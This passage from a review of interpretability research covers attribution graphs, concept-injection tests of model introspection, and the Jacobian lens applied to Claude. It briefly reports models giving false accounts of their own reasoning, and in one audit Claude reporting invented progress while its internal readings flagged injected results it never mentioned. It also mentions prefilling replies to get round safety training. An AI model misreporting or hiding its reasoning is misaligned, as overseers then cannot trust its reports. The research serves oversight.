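The cases traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came out in October 2024, are a selection of successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but also as a biased sample of what the model does. Even on the successful prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the computation. Analyzing a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and a modern chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

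One false explanation of one sum refutes the claim that a model's explanations always match its computation, but it doesn't show how often they fail to match. The hint tests do measure rates, but only of how often the text mentions one influence that the experimenter already knows about.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for small open models such as Gemma 2 2B. According to the review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their colleagues, several groups have since reproduced many of the original kinds of findings, though the behaviours they studied were often simpler and error nodes frequently blocked the trace. The review also stresses that a graph records one run, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

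A more serious problem is that a graph can predict the output correctly but show the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, demonstrates this in a toy network whose true workings were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, a change favored by the pressure to keep few features active. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. A model may therefore have performed an intermediate step that is missing from its graph. This matters most for the invented cosine, because the evidence that the model guessed is that no calculation was visible. The evidence for backwards reasoning is stronger because changing the user's suggestion changed the result.

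Researchers have begun to compare explanations with internal evidence more systematically. For two-step questions and classification, *NeuroFaith* (2025) checks whether the explanation a model gives after answering agrees with an analysis of its activations. The faithfulness of an explanation corresponded roughly to a direction in the model's activations. A probe could use that direction to flag doubtful explanations quickly, and adding it to the activations made the explanations more faithful.

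## Whether models can detect states planted in their activations

A model's report about itself is hard to check because nobody has a full account of the computation to compare it with. Concept injection, which Lindsey introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by planting a known state in the model and asking what it notices. The experimenter knows the right answer, can leave the state out on some trials, and can keep the text identical throughout so that it gives no clue about the planted state. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the method to neurosurgery.

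### Planting a concept and asking about it

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activation at one layer just before the reply began. The same recording for many other words gave an average to subtract:

*v*(bread) = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(other words)

The subtraction removes what these prompts have in common, such as being requests for information. During the test, the software adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at the same layer. A larger multiple makes the injection stronger.

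The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply. A reply counts as a success only if it claims a detection before mentioning the concept and then names the concept correctly. If the reply mentioned the concept first, the model could infer the injection from its own words.

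In one trial, the vector came from text written in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as overly intense, but Lindsey warns that details like this may be invented. The experiment can verify only whether the model detected the injected thought and named it correctly.

Across 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse. None of the production models reported a detection in 100 control trials, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Base models had so many false alarms that none did better than guessing.

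A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much more informative than a "no". If half the trials contain an injection and the model detects one in five of those injections, there is still a 44% chance that a concept was injected when the model answers "no".

Lindsey also tested other explanations for the claimed detections. The injection did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". Another possibility was that the injection made the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and that claiming a detection was the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18% over 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9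 in 100.

Detection also depended on the prompt explaining what to look for. When the prompt left out this explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

### Reading back an earlier state

In the main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so the model doesn't have to consult a past state. Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether it can. The model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When the experimenter then asks whether it meant to say that word, the model usually calls it an accident.

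When the experimenter also injected the "bread" vector at positions before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on the stored states. Injecting the vector later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. This is good evidence that a model can use cached information about what it was about to say, rather than just working it out again from the text. But the model also invented a reason why "bread" had come to mind, so it could draw on an earlier state and still give a false account of where that state came from.

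In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect an injected concept from its stored states alone. They added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed a user's message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, kept the resulting keys and values, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The vector could therefore affect the answer only through the KV cache.

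With no extra information in the prompt, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how keys and values carry information forward, including Janus's argument about the number of routes, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

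The model's answers to the plain question suggested that it had detected nothing, but its middle layers suggested otherwise. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to each layer's vector. Runs with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48. By layers 58 to 62, the reading for "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, and the last two or three layers then pushed it back down.

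The cache also contained information about which concept the researchers had planted. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice of number from layer 62. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the planted concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). A general disturbance couldn't produce this, nor could a tendency to say the concept's name, since the answer was a number. Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

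The prompt's effect is hard to explain as the model learning how to introspect. The most successful of 24 prompts was a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", placed after meaningless filler text. Accuracy with this prompt was 84%, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Telling the model, falsely, that someone had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing, when it was given the document that had helped Qwen.

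### A push towards "yes"

An injection can change a model's answer to a yes-or-no question without the model detecting anything. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that injections at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B seemed to give detection rates of up to 97%, after adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no". They then repeated the injections but asked factual questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and "yes" became more likely by almost the same amount. At the highest strength, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the average difference between the two was 0.01.

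Larger models usually pass this control, but it may be too easy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection caused almost no shift on questions with obvious answers, but shifted answers by up to 26 percentage points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it shifted these answers more than it shifted the answer about injection.

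Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that more closely resembled the real one. They asked Qwen3-235B whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two cases, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate under the same conditions, so there seems to be a real effect, but a good part of the raw detection rate probably comes from a general willingness to agree. *Introspection or Entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong that re-examines the method, also compares "yes" answers on introspective and factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not meet its criteria for introspection.

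A better test asks a question that a model can't get right just by being more inclined to say "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one, and asked the model which sentence had received the injection. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for a particular number would not help. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

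The model could do both only when the injection was in the first few layers. The 88% came from injections at layer 2, and accuracy in finding the sentence had fallen to chance by layer 11 of 32. The researchers attribute this to the model needing many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, while the disturbance fades from layer to layer. In a simpler version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 attended more to the right sentence after an injection at layer 2. But the logit lens showed the right answer in only 28% of cases at layer 4, rising to 72% by layer 20.

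This makes the 88% result less relevant to reasoning than it seems. An injection at layer 2 is more like changing the words a model reads than changing a conclusion it has drawn, because a concept such as "spider" in the question about webs appears only in later layers. Lindsey's injections in Claude worked best much deeper in the network, but Lindsey did not ask Claude to locate them.

### Noticing something without knowing what

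Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored noticing and naming separately in two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also scored them separately, in Gemma 3 27B. The table gives results from all three studies and from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. The ranges cover different injection layers.

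| Model | Study | Claims detection after an injection | Also names the concept | Claims detection without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
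| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | Tested separately | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, informative document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | Tested separately | 0.8% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald leave out garbled replies, which strong injections often produce, and the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder are probabilities, not counts of replies.

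When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The wrong answers were common, concrete and pleasant words, like those a person might give when asked to name any word, and were not related to what the researchers had planted. If the models had partial access to the planted concept, their mistakes should be related to it, such as "music" after an injection of "trumpets".

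Other results from the same study suggest that the model detects an injection and names the injected concept in separate steps. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names came after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model detected it about as often as when it continued, but mentioned the concept far less often for injections in the later layers. The simplest explanation is that the model detects a disturbance early on, and the continuing injection then steers it towards the right word.

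Not every result fits this. In Qwen2.5-Coder, prompts that made the model better at detecting a planted vector also tended to make it better at picking the vector's concept from a set of nine, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers had removed the vector before they asked. They found no significant correlation in two larger models. Perhaps information about the concept stays in the cache in many models, but only some can use it.

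### How the detection works

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects a planted vector. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. Soon after the injection, other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to the vector and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other components, in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming.

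One direction explains much of the variation in detection between concepts, but not all of it. Macar and colleagues used opposite vectors, such as "justice" minus "bread" and "bread" minus "justice", to test a simpler account in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If detection depended on a single direction, both vectors in a pair could not trigger it, because one would point the wrong way. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both vectors triggered detection in 23% of cases.

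The ability appears only after the base model has had further training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The developers of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B published copies from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the ability appeared. The first copy to distinguish trials with an injection from those without came after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect, and the subject of the pairs made little difference.

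This stage also adds a habit of denial, which probably hides some detections. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to the model, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without increasing false alarms. Because this vector is the same on every trial, it cannot carry information about whether an injection took place, so it must be helping the model use or express a signal that was already there.

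Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and they inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with a label or "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written. The table shows averages over six kinds of label.

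| Model | Finds the right position (chance is 10%) | Correctly answers "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures overstate typical performance, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Results were also much worse than average in some conditions. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama wrongly reported a position on 87% of the trials without an injection.

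In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. To separate the two roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. Qwen3-4B then named the position from the router heads' run in 38% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3%.

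The study also helps to explain why models miss so many injections. Concepts that the models located well changed the gate heads' keys only 8% to 22% more than other concepts did, but the heads' queries picked up 20% to 80% more of the main change. A missed concept may therefore be just as strongly present in the activations as a detected one, but in a form that these heads read poorly.

### Unusual states and altered ones

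Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's design cannot show whether a model is responding to the alteration of its activations or to being in an unusual state, because every injection trial involves both. They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This puts the model in an unusual state without directly altering its activations.

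Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they often classed the obsession trials as injections. When the researchers added a third option, manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose the option that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test but failed the three-option version.

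Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the cause is internal and the report doesn't directly translate the disturbance into words. They also tested simpler mechanisms. When they wrote the concept's name at one of the ten positions in the text, without an injection, the models rarely reported that position. When they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models located them less often than chance. The models are therefore unlikely to be relying only on vector length, as in the rule that Singh and colleagues imagined.

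Much of the disagreement is about what "introspection" should cover. Singh and colleagues say that a genuine monitor could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, so failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks one. They conclude only that passing the original test is not good evidence for one, which seems right. For anyone who wants to recover a model's reasoning, however, how little the model's reports contain is a bigger problem than its confusing a prompt with an injection.

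The findings also vary between studies of the same model. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication in a model where Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of up to 32%. Scoring may explain some of the gap, since Lederman and Mahowald's figure falls to at most 13% under Lindsey's stricter standard, which also requires the model to name the planted state correctly. Singh and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B either. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a weak effect in that model with a plain prompt, at 55% accuracy, but accuracy was between 79% and 94% when any document preceded the question.

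Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research and reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. The post examines how much a model's trained habit of denying mental states affects its answers, and how much of the evidence could come from factors other than introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these factors can produce much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Definitive conclusions are not yet possible, partly because only their developers can test the most promising models.

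Shiller reasonably argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models really are different. Lindsey's controls ruled out a general push towards "yes" in Claude, but not the more specific kind that Lederman and Mahowald later found in Qwen, which agreed to absurd claims about its experiences. Anthropic could test Claude for this and also try the obsession prompt. On the other hand, denial can hide a signal as well as make a model look more reliable than it is, and the jump from 10.8% to 63.8% in Gemma is too large to be explained by the accompanying rise in false alarms. The open models probably have some internal signal of a disturbance, which their answers convey badly.

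### From planted concepts to ordinary reasoning

Lindsey suggests that models may detect planted concepts by checking for activations that don't fit the context. This mechanism could catch a concept unrelated to the text, but it would miss the steps of ordinary reasoning. For example, when a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a representation of "spider" is what the context calls for. A model could therefore be excellent at detecting planted concepts and still be unable to report how it arrived at "8".

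Researchers have also tested models on states that arise naturally, but it is hard to rule out other explanations for a model's success. In one method, a model sees sentences with labels derived from its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could do this as well as the model, using only the embeddings of the input words. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Natural activations depend on the text, so someone who reads the text can often predict them. Injected states don't depend on the text, so they provide a clean test of whether a model has access to its activations, though under unnatural conditions.

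Lindsey's experiment with the unwanted word comes closest to ordinary use, where it is useful for a model to track which words were its own. Users sometimes write part of a model's reply to get round its safety training, and a model that can compare the reply with its earlier prediction is better able to detect this. But the comparison concerns a single word, and it doesn't require access to what led the model to predict one word rather than another.

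Lindsey also studied states that a model forms on request. When the prompt told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, the vector for "aquariums" was present in its activations as it wrote. The vector faded to its usual level by the last layer, so it did not affect the text. The researcher could therefore detect a state that the model had formed without injection and had not expressed in its writing. The experiment did not test whether the model could later report how strongly it had represented aquariums, or at which words.

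Poor results on injections don't show that a model would be poor at detecting the states it forms in ordinary reasoning. Training never exposed these models to planted vectors, but it gave them a lot of practice using the representations they normally form. A model that misses four injections out of five might therefore be much better at detecting its own intermediate results. To report its reasoning, though, it would have to do more than name a concept. For 36 + 59, it would have to say that it combined an approximate sum with the sum's last digit. An experiment that plants one word at a time cannot test whether it could do that.

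## Which internal states a model can put into words

Researchers can also test which of the states a model forms in ordinary use, rather than planted concepts, it can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this for several Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They found that Claude's reports draw on only a small part of each activation, although the rest also shapes what it writes.

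### How the Jacobian lens works

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which produced the readings of 21, 42 and 49 inside Claude. It uses tables of derivatives called Jacobian matrices. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much the *i*th number in the last layer's vector changes per unit change in the *j*th number in an earlier layer's vector.

Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over each position *t* of the earlier vector, and over every position *t′* from *t* onwards:

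*J*(*ℓ*) = average over passages, *t* and *t′* ≥ *t* of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

This gives one matrix for each layer *ℓ*. To read an activation *h* from that layer, the software multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps, which are rescaling and the unembedding matrix *W*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*ℓ*) *h*))

A single multiplication replaces all the remaining layers and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores make up the reading. Each token also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of *W* *J*(*ℓ*).

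The averaging matters because a concept can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose a small nudge along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 on each of 100 prompts, and also raises the score for "eight" by 3 on the one prompt that asks about legs. Averaged over all the prompts, the effect is still 2 on "spider" but only 0.03 on "eight". The average therefore reflects what the direction generally makes the model more likely to say, and mostly hides an effect specific to one prompt.

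### Two older lenses

The logit lens, which produced the readings of "spider" and "eight" in Gemma, leaves *J*(*ℓ*) out of the formula, so it works only to the extent that middle and late layers use the same directions. The tuned lens has a matrix for each layer, plus a constant vector, but researchers train it to reproduce the model's final prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on the unstated intermediate step "Mars". They number layers by percentage of the model's depth. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards because its training rewards predicting the answer early. In the first third of the network, it makes almost no use of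 the activation, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant it adds.

The researchers also assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found these steps more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, even when the researchers averaged over only ten passages. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, so a tool that predicts a model's answers well may reveal little about how the model reaches them.

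Anthropic published three invited outside reviews of this work as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, explains why derivatives work better than a trained map for reading activations. A trained map learns what the last layer will contain whenever an activation represents basketball, including everything the later layers will infer from it. A derivative measures the effect of slightly strengthening that representation. The change is too small to trigger new inferences in the later layers, so the reading stays close to what the activation already contains.

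### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual vector has entries, so the J-lens vectors together can usually express any activation in many different ways. Without a limit on how many can be combined, every state would count as something the model could say. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all combinations of at most *k* J-lens vectors with positive weights, where *k* is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in that set nearest to the activation.

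A two-dimensional example shows how the J-space differs from an ordinary subspace. If three J-lens vectors lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and *k* is 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin, even though the vectors together span the whole plane. An activation of length 1 at 30 degrees is nearest to the ray at 45 degrees. Its J-space component has length cos 15° ≈ 0.97, and the remainder has length sin 15° ≈ 0.26. Researchers measure shares of variance by squared length, so the component holds 93% of the variance and the remainder 7%.

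In Claude, the proportions are roughly the reverse. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random vectors would explain. The researchers also checked the features of a sparse autoencoder, which learns directions without the J-lens. After they excluded features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% lined up with the J-space. Features outside the J-space included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down.

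### Which part reaches the answer

To find out which part of its internal state the model reports from, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and Claude said "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby".

They then repeated the swap with whole concept vectors, made as in Lindsey's injection experiments. They split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. The table shows the results of this experiment and a similar one on two-step questions.

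| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers, when naming an item | Answer changes to match, on a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a test of whether later layers were rebuilding the concept. If the rest of the representation changes, a later layer may write the new concept into the J-space, where the model may be able to report it. Blocking this removed the small effect that changing the rest of the representation had on naming.

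Some of the naming result follows from how the tool works. A J-lens vector is a direction that makes a word more likely, so adding one should make the model say the word. The remainder is roughly at right angles to the J-lens vectors in the split, which would normally include the word's own vector, so the lens predicts that the remainder will have little effect. That prediction is an average over unrelated passages, and the experiment adds evidence that it holds for the full network on these prompts. The J-space part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the rest, but the researchers gave every swap the same length, so 59% and 5% compare the two parts' effects per unit of length.

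The team got a similar result when they injected the two parts separately while Claude read a question about injected thoughts. Claude named the concept nearly as often with the J-space part as with a pure J-lens vector. It rarely did so with the other part, even at several times the strength. Claude's reply began with a prewritten claim to have detected something, so the test measured whether Claude could name a concept, not whether it would notice one.

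The researchers also identified some of the attention heads that carry this information from the question to the reply. They looked for heads that copy J-space directions strongly and accurately, and removed the top 1% in the relevant layers. Claude then named the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower this rate. Removing the selected heads had little effect on ordinary text, where Claude's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Reading back an earlier state therefore seems to depend heavily on a small set of heads, at least for states of this kind.

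### Unspoken steps in reasoning

Two-step questions are a better test, because the model never says the word whose representation changes. However, the J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", so swapping "spider" for "ant" could have directly changed the model's answer about the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers, at different depths. Swaps of the middle term took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

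For the results in the table, the researchers used 90 two-step prompts and built the representation of each middle term without the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all middle terms. The part of the representation in the J-space held 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it worked as well as swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping the rest of the representation changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

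Claude's unspoken steps can also occur in sequence. In the sum that leads through 21 and 42 to 49, the number 21 reached the top of the J-lens reading at around layer 71. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. The team confirmed the order without the lens by replacing activations at each depth. In a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light," so the planned word also influenced the word before it.

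All these steps are in a form the model could put into words, so true reports of them are possible. But the researchers tested reasoning and reporting on different prompts, so they did not check whether Claude could report a step it had just used.

### Information the model uses but does not report from

When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right column, so it must track how many characters the line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave it such passages with three different tasks. They also swapped any count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties at every position.

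| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readings | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right column | No change |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

These results are for one passage, but the pattern was the same across eleven. Claude broke its lines correctly in every case, so it must have had information about the length. But the count appeared in the J-space only when the task required Claude to state it or to work something out from it. It appeared most often in the first-letter task, even though Claude never wrote the count there.

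The unchanged line break is weak evidence because the J-space held no numbers during that task, so the swap had almost nothing to change. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed the question. Asked to name the language, it answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

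The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so a concept can be present in the J-space without affecting the task. This limits what we can conclude from a reading alone. The continuation might also have stayed the same simply because the swap applied only to the question, and the model could still get the language from the passage. That explanation doesn't fit the line-length test, where the swap covered every position, so the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

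Other tests show that a model's reportable label for a property can change without its underlying representation of that property changing, and vice versa. In one test, researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens readings, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved. The reverse happened with verb tense. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. A model's report could therefore reflect what a prompt told it to think about, while the rest of its computation followed the text it had read.

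Gurnee and colleagues relate these findings to work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey on how models keep track of people and things in a text. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model can store the same name or trait in two formats, or slots, one for the entity now under discussion and another for entities that came up earlier. The model can access only the first slot when answering explicit questions about that information. Suppose a story introduces Ana, a doctor, and then turns to Ben. The model may still hold "doctor" in the slot for earlier entities, where it can affect the text. If a reader then asks about Ana's job, the model presumably has to get the answer from somewhere else, such as the tokens that first described her.

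These cases are good evidence that a model can fail to report its reasoning even when a path exists from the state to the answer, because the state is in a form that the model does not report from. They also show that this failure is not always permanent. In another experiment, Claude read the same passage after one of two questions. When it had to predict the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in its J-space. When it had to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage.

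In that experiment, the question came before the passage. But when someone asks a model to explain an answer, the question comes afterwards, when the activations at earlier positions are already fixed. In response, the model can only compute a reportable version at later positions, from the keys and values available there.

A model's answer may also tell the user less than they want to know. In the line-length test, the J-space contained the result of the counting, but the experiment did not test whether Claude could say how it had counted. The same gap between result and method may explain why Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method, although its computation had followed other paths. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare that case to people who invent explanations of their own mental processes, but they say the evidence linking it to the J-space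 is still limited. Researchers could test the link by checking whether the features for the rough size and the last digit of the sum lie outside the J-space.

### What the lens recovers

The J-lens identifies words that an activation disposes the model to say, so it is best at finding things the model could have said but didn't. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported invented progress instead. While Claude was reading the results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but Claude's reply didn't mention any such suspicion.

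In another test, Gurnee and colleagues started Claude's reply with an option Claude had earlier rejected. Immediately afterwards, the J-lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when the reply started with the option Claude preferred. In 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the rejected option, so a user who read only the text would see no sign of a conflict.

J-lens readings can be very useful to someone who doesn't trust a model's account. But they cover information in a reportable form, so they don't show that the model was unable to report it. The information hardest for a model to report tends to lie outside the J-space, where the J-lens can't read it, so recovering it takes other tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

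### Capacity, and what fails without the J-space

A median of about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in the middle layers. They express fewer separate ideas than that, because several vectors can express one idea. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens reading already contained "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any one point, and one or two within a single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the reading within a few words.

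The limit applies to each position separately. A later token can attend to many earlier positions, so a model may have access to far more reportable content across a whole text than at any one token. However, a silent calculation seems to take up much of the capacity at a position. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied an unrelated sentence, and the answer appeared in the readings in 95% of trials. When Claude also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruits, the figure fell to 72%.

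They then tested what Claude could do with much of the J-space removed. At every position, across a band of layers, they took out the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words Claude was about to say. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

When the removal covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. In ordinary text, the removal mostly changed predictions that relied on an unspoken inference, such as inferring the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

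The researchers describe the J-space as necessary for flexible thinking but not for automatic processing. Their results also fit a different division, because the tasks the model could still do without the J-space ask it to choose among given options or copy from a text, while most of those it could no longer do ask it to produce its own answer. It could still answer general-knowledge questions in a multiple-choice test, but not in TriviaQA, where it has to supply the answer. The researchers concede that they cannot predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

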